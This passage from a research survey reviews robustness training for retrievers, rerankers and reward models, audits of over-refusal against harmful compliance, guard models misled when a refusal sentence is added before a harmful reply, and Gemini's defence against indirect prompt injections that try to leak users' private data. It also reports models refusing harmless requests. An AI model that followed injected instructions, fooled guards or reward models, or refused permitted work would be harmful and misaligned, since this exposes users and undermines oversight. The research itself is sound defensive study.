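| Retriever, inserted sentence | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Retriever, inserted query | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Reranker, simple edits | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Reranker, gradient swaps | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Reranker, contextual swaps | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
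| Reranker, inserted sentence | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Reranker, inserted query | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Reward model, simple edits | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Reward model, gradient swaps | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Reward model, contextual swaps | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Reward model, inserted sentence | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

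Training on simple edits, gradient swaps or insertions always helped against the same manipulation, but testing each objective only on its own attack would have missed how differently they transfer. Training on simple edits also protected all three models against both kinds of swap, but it made the reranker more vulnerable to inserted sentences. Embedding perturbation helped the retriever against inserted sentences but not the reward model. Insertion training did not protect the reranker against edits, but it protected the reward model against all of them, and more consistently than embedding perturbation did.

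A correlation gives the direction of an effect but not its size, so the next table shows the results at medium strength. It gives the average number of steps an attack needed for simple edits, gradient swaps and contextual swaps, in that order, with failures counted as 512. The other columns give the percentage of inserted sentences that raised the score.

| Training | Reranker, steps | Reranker, inserted | Reward model, steps | Reward model, inserted |
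|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 122 / 62 / 88 | 21.1 | 98 / 94 / 49 | 2.33 |
| Simple edits | 270 / 106 / 115 | 23.0 | 256 / 176 / 71 | 1.79 |
| Gradient swaps | 202 / 178 / 111 | 21.8 | 226 / 258 / 76 | 2.04 |
| Embedding perturbation | 168 / 76 / 91 | 20.1 | 148 / 123 / 66 | 1.99 |
| Insertion | 112 / 52 / 83 | 0.20 | 163 / 142 / 74 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrase | 114 / 55 / 88 | 21.1 | 128 / 118 / 61 | 2.23 |
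| All except paraphrase | 273 / 151 / 116 | 0.32 | 276 / 272 / 83 | 0.03 |

The failure to transfer is clearest in the reranker, where only training that included insertions moved the success rate of inserted sentences far from 21%. The evidence that simple-edit training does harm is weaker. Such training raised the rate to 28.9% at the lowest strength, 23.0% at medium and 23.4% at the highest, so the harm did not increase steadily with training strength. Tamber and colleagues give one figure per setting, and variation between training runs could account for part of the pattern. In the reward model, inserted sentences rarely succeeded even after standard training, which left little room for any objective to help.

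Insertion training may have transferred in the reward model because hundreds of edits fill a reply with irrelevant words, much as an inserted sentence does, but that explanation should also apply to the reranker. The two models differ in size, pre-training and data, and only the reranker was also trained on inserted queries, so the comparison can't show that scoring replies rather than passages caused the difference.

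### Strength, combination and ordinary accuracy

The strength of training matters as much as the variety of objectives. Tamber and colleagues conclude that combining objectives generally gives the most robust models, which holds fairly well at medium strength. But the reward model trained only on gradient swaps at the highest strength withstood an average of 403, 382 and 140 steps, compared with 276, 272 and 83 for the combined model, with almost the same ordinary accuracy (62.8% and 62.9%). For the retriever and reranker, strong training on simple edits alone matched or beat the combined model on all three editing attacks. The combined model has a clear advantage only on inserted content, which none of these single objectives covered.

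The strengths are also not comparable between objectives, because Tamber and colleagues set the medium level separately for each one, aiming for the lowest loss on held-out ordinary examples. Embedding perturbation at its medium level may therefore constrain the model less than gradient swaps at theirs. The broader transfer of simple edits could also come from their diversity, since they include several operations on characters and words, whereas the embedding attack takes a single step.

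At medium strength, none of the objectives reduced ordinary effectiveness much. The average score, out of 100, went from 57.0 to 56.8–58.1 for the retriever, from 61.5 to 61.5–62.4 for the reranker, and from 63.3 to 62.7–63.4 for the reward model. Embedding perturbation gave the retriever its largest gain, although the robustness it produced was uneven. In refusal training, by contrast, robustness often came with over-refusal. A similar loss on some kinds of text might not show up in these averages.

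How large the robustness gains appear depends heavily on the attacker's effort. Strong simple-edit training reduced the attack success rate on the retriever from 72% to 9% with a small search, but only from 99.7% to 78% with the full search. Some successful attacks may not be errors, since contextual swaps can turn a rejected reply into a better one.

Tamber and colleagues then used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train a Llama-3.1-8B chat model. When they used the stronger of two penalties for drifting from the original model, a judge preferred the chat model trained against the medium-strength combined reward model in 46.1% of comparisons, and the one trained against the standard reward model in 39.9%. The chat model trained against the combined reward model also drifted less. These results are consistent with the combined reward model being harder to exploit, but it was also slightly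 more accurate than the standard one (67.8% compared with 66.9%). A higher-strength version was only 67.1% accurate but produced an equally good chat model, which suggests that accuracy does not fully explain the improvement. Tamber and colleagues did not train a chat model against a reward model with a single robustness objective, so it is unclear which bias mattered.

### Replies borrowed from other prompts

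The penalties in that study discourage undeserved score increases but don't require the score to rise when a reply improves. Ordinary preference pairs have to provide that signal, and they mix quality with features such as length and formatting.

Liu and colleagues use replies to other prompts to separate how well a reply answers its prompt from features such as length and formatting. They label a reply written for the prompt as better than one written for a different prompt, and they label two replies to other prompts as a tie. Long, well-formatted replies then often lose because they answer the wrong question, so length and formatting predict the label less well. The method does not require a list of irrelevant features.

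On RewardBench, a set of reply pairs with known preferences, this raised the accuracy of a Gemma-2-9B reward model from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on difficult chat pairs but fell by 4 points on reasoning. A chat model trained on the new reward model's preferences wrote replies averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 for one trained on the original's, and had a higher length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 (52.5%, up from 33.5%).

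In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues introduced a bias by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen replies in the training data. They then added the phrase to some candidate replies and used each reward model to pick the best one. The model with augmented training picked replies with the phrase less often than the ordinary model.

Removing the ties lowered the adjusted win rate only from 52.5% to 51.7% and slightly raised the score on a conversation benchmark, so most of the benefit came from pairs in which only one reply was on topic. The augmented set also had 2.4 million examples, compared with 700,000 in the original set, and Liu and colleagues kept only added examples that the first reward model had judged poorly, so more training on hard examples may explain part of the gain.

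### One answer pair under causal and neutral edits

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add edits to the quality of the reply itself. In their method, Crome, a language model names attributes that should determine quality, such as accuracy, and rewrites replies to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. These causal pairs resemble counterfactual augmentation of classifiers, except that the label is a preference. Neutral pairs carry a tie label and train the reward model to ignore everything else. For a difference in score $\Delta$, their loss is

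$$\tfrac12\big[\log(1+e^{-\Delta})+\log(1+e^{\Delta})\big],$$

which is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The chosen reply gives ten minutes and uses bullet points, while the rejected reply gives two minutes in plain text. Let $a$ be the points a reward model adds to a reply's score for the right time, $b$ the points for bullet points on any reply, and $c$ the extra points for bullet points on a relevant reply.

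| Pair | Question | Label | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, ten minutes / plain, two minutes | Eggs | First is better | $a+b+c$ |
| Bullets, ten minutes / bullets, two minutes | Eggs | First is better | $a$ |
| Plain, ten minutes / plain, two minutes | Eggs | First is better | $a$ |
| Bullets, ten minutes / plain, two minutes | Capital of Peru | Tie | $b$ |
| Bullets, ten minutes / plain, ten minutes | Eggs | Tie | $b+c$ |

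The original pair doesn't show whether the chosen reply was preferred for its accuracy or its formatting. The second and third rows are causal edits, one making the chosen reply worse and the other improving the rejected one. The model can fit both only by rewarding the right time. In the fourth row, neither reply answers the question, so the tie label penalises the model for favouring bullet points in general.

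The fourth row is Crome's main kind of neutral pair, and it leaves $c$ untouched. A reward model could still favour bullet points whenever a reply is relevant, and the original pair would encourage this. Srivastava and colleagues describe the intended lesson in nearly the same way, as rewarding bullet points only if the content is relevant. The last row would remove the remaining bias, because it matches the content while keeping the question, although a rewrite meant to match the content may change it. Srivastava and colleagues also tested pairs of this kind, which gave the best results on reworded replies, while the unrelated-question pairs did best on RewardBench. Every version with neutral pairs did better on average than causal pairs alone.

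### Reported gains and their possible causes

The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over three training runs, for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that compare two replies directly. All three started from the same set of about 60,000 preference pairs. The altered pairs come from reWordBench, which applies changes such as paraphrasing and added punctuation to RewardBench.

| Test | Standard | Liu and colleagues' method | Crome |
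|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Difficult chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Altered pairs | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| Held-out pairs from the training source | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

Crome scored 6 to 12 points higher than Liu and colleagues' method on safety in all six combinations of base model and reward-model type, but lower on difficult chat in three of them. Crome was also more accurate on altered pairs, mostly because it ranks better in general. By Srivastava and colleagues' own measure, accuracy dropped by 19.8% between the ordinary and altered pairs for Crome and by 21.5% for Liu and colleagues' method, so Crome was only slightly less sensitive to the alterations.

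The gains may also come from knowledge in the edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote them, and edits that make a reply more accurate or safer contain information about accuracy and safety. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote the edits instead, Crome's lead over the earlier method fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on the altered pairs. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as evidence that the causal method itself works. Training on the same number of new, unedited pairs labelled by Gemini would test that claim, much as Huang and colleagues' comparison did for inference.

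With all the reward models, choosing from more replies to harmful prompts made the selected replies more harmful, but the increase was smaller with Crome than with the standard reward model. Attacks succeeded 32.2% of the time when Crome picked the better of two replies and 39.4% when it picked the best of 32. With the standard model, the rate rose from 32.8% to 42.1%.

Other methods change the model's internal representation or target particular biases. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) starts from Veitch and colleagues' invariance condition and filters irrelevant information out of the representation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) fine-tunes reward models on counterfactual pairs that penalise five features. Miscalibration against human preferences fell by 22.8% for vagueness and 17.1% for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structured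 formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The training overcorrected because the original reward models had favoured structure no more than people did, and sycophancy less than people did. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a more selective procedure that first looks for a reward model's biases, then uses GPT-4o to rewrite rejected replies to include them.

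## Refusal patterns in released models

Released models differ in many ways besides their training objectives, and developers seldom disclose those objectives. A pattern of refusals can therefore be consistent with an explanation without proving it. Audits can still show whether different errors tend to occur together. A single released model can also be evidence against a universal claim, such as the claim that no model can refuse nearly all harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones.

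### Over-refusal and harmful compliance

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight chat models. One of their tests was *OR-Bench* (2024), which contains 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, plus about 600 toxic prompts. They used another language model as a judge to measure how often each model refused the harmless prompts and how often it answered the toxic ones unsafely.

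The reported over-refusal rates range from 0.26% to 40.70%, although the full results list 22 models and include a lower rate of 0.04% for Mistral-7B. Over-refusal had almost no correlation with harmful compliance (r = −0.032).

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
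| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.13% | 15.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The two Qwen models show that a model can reject plain toxic requests without refusing many harmless ones. But the toxic prompts contained no optimised suffixes or other jailbreaks, so the results don't show that a model can resist those attacks without refusing more harmless requests. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies to only 0.30% of these prompts, but when Hu and colleagues tested the same model, at least one attack succeeded for every harmful request.

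The near-zero correlation also depends heavily on Airavata, which did badly on both measures. Without it, the correlation in the published results is about −0.38, which suggests a trade-off but could be due to chance with so few models. Measurement noise would also hide a trade-off. When a second judge model scored the same replies, the two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. If 0.356 reflects the reliability of the harmful-compliance measure, even a perfect trade-off would appear as a correlation of about −0.6.

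Even a precise correlation of zero across models would not rule out a trade-off within each model. Suppose a model that recognises harm poorly refuses 10% of harmless requests and complies with 20% of harmful ones, and stricter training changes these rates to 20% and 10%. In a model that recognises harm better, the same training raises refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 10% and lowers compliance with harmful ones from 10% to 0%. In both models, stricter training raises one error rate by 10 percentage points and lowers the other by the same amount, but the correlation between the two rates across the four versions is zero.

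In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) found a much stronger link between handling harmful prompts safely and refusing harmless ones, using newly generated prompts and a set of models that included closed ones. The rank correlation was about 0.78 across the 14 models in their main results. Claude-3.5 handled 99.3% of the harmful prompts safely but answered only 67.8% of the harmless ones, while Gemini 3 scored 55.5% and 100%. Claude-4.5 was one exception, with scores of 93.2% and 96.8%, both higher than GPT-4o's 68.0% and 96.1%.

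The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference between the audits. Deniz and colleagues favoured prompts on which models disagreed, and a general readiness to refuse probably matters most on such borderline requests. Their harmful prompts also included both plain requests and reworded versions that kept the harmful intent.

### Defences added to the same model

A closer test of the trade-off trains one released model in different ways. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with three models in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*. The table gives the average attack success rate, then the average over-refusal rate, in percent. DPO trains on preferences between replies, CB alters the internal representations of harmful text, and RB adds a further alignment term to CB.

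| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.1 / 13.5 | 13.7 / 40.3 | 18.1 / 15.1 |
| DPO | 16.9 / 59.7 | 5.2 / 55.9 | 6.3 / 56.8 |
| CB | 9.3 / 37.5 | 7.5 / 45.2 | 16.9 / 15.6 |
| RB | 4.0 / 81.1 | 5.5 / 76.0 | 7.9 / 64.9 |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues' method | 12.2 / 21.0 | 8.6 / 25.4 | 17.1 / 14.8 |

Most large gains in robustness came with much more over-refusal, a pattern that the correlation across released models would not have shown. The amount of over-refusal that came with a given gain varied widely. On Mistral, CB stopped more attacks than DPO and also refused fewer harmless prompts. On Llama-3, the new method reduced both successful attacks and over-refusal. It gives less weight to malicious training examples that resemble over-refused prompts, and it trains the model to refuse after a harmful reply has begun.

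The method uses 1,000 over-refusal prompts from OR-Bench, and one of the three over-refusal tests is OR-Bench's hard subset, so familiarity with that kind of prompt may have helped on that test. On Llama-3, over-refusal also fell from 44.4% to 24.8% on a separate test, FalseReject, but rose by a percentage point on PHTest. The results are evidence that robustness doesn't require a fixed amount of over-refusal, though they don't show that a model can be strongly robust without any drawback.

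### How much the test matters

Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the full OR-Bench set in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, but 65.2% of the hard subset in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that models refused far more often when researchers chose prompts close to the models' internal boundary between safe and unsafe. Researchers can use an over-refusal rate to rank models on one set of prompts, but not to estimate how often ordinary users will get an unnecessary refusal.

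Measured refusal rates also depend on scoring. On XSTest, Al Hasan and Biswas give Llama-3-8B an over-refusal rate of 4.2%, whereas two evaluations by other researchers found that the original model left 20% and 34% of the safe prompts unanswered. Part of the gap may come from dividing by the wrong number of prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas's XSTest rates are all multiples of 1/450, and the full test has 450 prompts, of which only 250 are safe. Dividing by 250 would raise Llama-3-8B's rate to 7.6%.

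Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the differences between models mainly to post-training, the stages that follow pre-training, because they found refusal rates more stable within model families than between them. However, that difference was not statistically significant, and over-refusal on OR-Bench ranged from 0.26% to 11.12% within the Llama family alone. The table's results for DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B are better evidence. Both models started from the same pre-trained model, so the gap of almost 16 points in harmful compliance must come from later training. That training differed in both data and objective, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

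### Refusals that depend on single words

A model that refuses because of particular words will make oversensitive errors on reworded requests. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested this on eight models of up to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen3.5, Llama, Gemma and Phi families.

They first looked for a common effect of harm-related words inside each model. They appended such a word to a prompt, then a neutral word of similar length, and subtracted the hidden activations just before the reply began. With 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, they split each difference into four parts:

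$$D_{pw}=\mu+A_p+B_w+I_{pw}.$$

Here $\mu$ is common to every case, $A_p$ depends on the prompt, $B_w$ on the word, and $I_{pw}$ on the combination of the two. In Qwen3.5-4B, $\mu$ accounted for 30% of the squared length of the differences and $B_w$ for 15%, so different harm words pushed the activations in largely the same direction.

This direction causally affects refusal. In all eight models, subtracting $1.5\mu$ after a harm word was added to the prompt removed 41% to 92% of the extra refusals. On unaltered prompts, adding $1.5\mu$ raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points, while adding random vectors of the same size changed it by at most 2 points.

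The researchers then scored 71,583 words by how far each moved Qwen3.5-4B along its direction. When they appended each of the ten highest-scoring words to harmless prompts that the model almost never refused, refusal was 37 points higher than with neutral words. In 98.6% of those refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of the request. The increase is therefore weaker evidence of an error than it looks, because a stray word can make a prompt's meaning unclear, and caution may then be reasonable.

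Replacing a word already in the request is a better test. In harmless OR-Bench prompts, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring content word with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusal rates fell by 5 to 29 points across the eight models, compared with 1 to 5 points when they replaced a word that scored near zero. Similar replacements in toxic prompts lowered refusal rates by 8 to 23 points, so correct refusals also depended partly on wording. The researchers used language models, not people, to check that the synonyms preserved the meaning, and some synonyms may have made the request itself milder.

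A word's effect also depends on the prompt and the model. Qwen3.5-4B's word scores from prompts it tended to refuse had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with its scores from prompts it normally answered. Scores agreed moderately between models, though 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight. This sensitivity to individual words resembles the CHASE-trained defender's refusals of figurative language, but Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita note that their experiments don't show that safety training created it. They suggest measuring the scores at successive points during training to see when the sensitivity appears.

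### Over-refused prompts inside the model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked for the cause of over-refusal in the hidden activations of the three models they later trained. They fitted probes to separate 100 malicious prompts from 100 harmless ones, then applied the probes to 100 over-refused prompts from OR-Bench. The probes separated the first two groups well at many layers but classified the over-refused prompts much like the malicious ones. The researchers conclude that the models can't effectively distinguish over-refused prompts from malicious ones.

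The probes don't establish this, because the researchers never trained them to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless questions about dangerous subjects. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, as in the study of latent adversarial training in Llama 2, so a probe could succeed by detecting dangerous subjects. Such a probe would group harmless questions about those subjects with the malicious prompts, even if the model represented the difference in intent elsewhere in its activations. A probe trained directly on malicious and over-refused prompts with matching subjects would test the conclusion better.

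### Refusal phrases that mislead guard models

Developers often add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks prompts and replies for harm. A guard model can learn to treat a reply as safe because it contains a refusal phrase, whatever else the reply contains. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces this possible shortcut to the training data. In WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, 10,651 of the 21,286 replies to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of them are labeled "unharmful". In another dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

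To test for this shortcut, they added a refusal sentence to the beginning of 282 harmful replies and left the rest of each reply unchanged. They tried three such sentences and three unrelated sentences as a control. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies for which at least one sentence changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful.

| Guard model | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
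|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard-7B recognised only 67% of the unaltered replies as harmful, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct detections. More complete refusals had a larger effect. A fragment without the refusal had no effect, a bare statement of inability changed 4.6% of verdicts, and a full refusal with an apology changed 37.7%. Four guards from the LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard families, whose developers have not specified the mix of training data, had rates of 6% to 18%.

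The pattern across datasets fits the proposed cause, but the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. Aegis2 includes 5,200 additional safe replies that explain harms or redirect the conversation, so its safe label depends less on an explicit refusal. A more direct test would train the same guard with and without harmful replies that contain refusal phrases and are correctly labeled as harmful. Adding these examples would work like counterfactual augmentation.

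Feng and colleagues instead switched off selected attention heads and neurons in seven guards. The average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while accuracy at detecting harm, measured by the F1 score, stayed almost the same. The guards also flagged 76.7% of the unaltered harmful replies, up from 71.6%, so some of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to call replies harmful.

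The shortcut can affect research as well as deployed filters. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita used GuardReasoner-8B to judge whether their word replacements led to harmful replies, and found that harmful replies rose by at most four points. That count could have missed replies that began with a refusal and then gave harmful help.

### Google DeepMind's tests before and after adversarial training

Outside audits lack a description of the training, which developers' own reports can supply. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial fine-tuning at Google DeepMind. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model retrieves for a user, such as an email. The tested attacks were meant to make the model send the user's private information to the attacker.

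The researchers generated successful attacks on varied conversations and paired each with a reply that ignored the injected instruction and carried out the user's request. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning. Unlike refusal training, this training teaches the model to keep helping the user, and the target reply is close to what the model would have written without the attack.

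They then attacked Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 with three methods, each adapted to the model under test. Averaged over an email and a calendar scenario, the attack success rate fell from 89% on Gemini 2.0 to 42% on Gemini 2.5. The improvement was greatest against attacks made of random-looking tokens, whose success rate fell from 74.8% to 4.2% for email and from 98.6% to zero for the calendar. The success rate of the stronger of two natural-language attacks fell from 99.8% to 53.6% for email, but only from 100% to 94.6% for the calendar, whose tool was absent from the adversarial training data.

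Gemini 2.5 appeared much more robust to attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. On 1,799 prompts, their success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had tested only these attacks.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also newer and more capable. Shi and colleagues suggest that its greater capability made the natural-language attacks harder to resist. If so, the figures understate the benefit of the training. Comparing versions of Gemini 2.5 trained with and without the adversarial examples would show whether they do.

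They also conclude that the training did not noticeably harm general ability, citing a preview version's score of 1392 on a public leaderboard, level with other top models. A leaderboard score wouldn't show a narrower side effect, such as ignoring legitimate instructions in an email when the user has asked the model to follow them.

An instruction not to reveal private information, placed after the retrieved text, made a larger difference in the calendar scenario. With it, the stronger natural-language attack succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The drawback is that users sometimes want a model to share private information with someone they trust.
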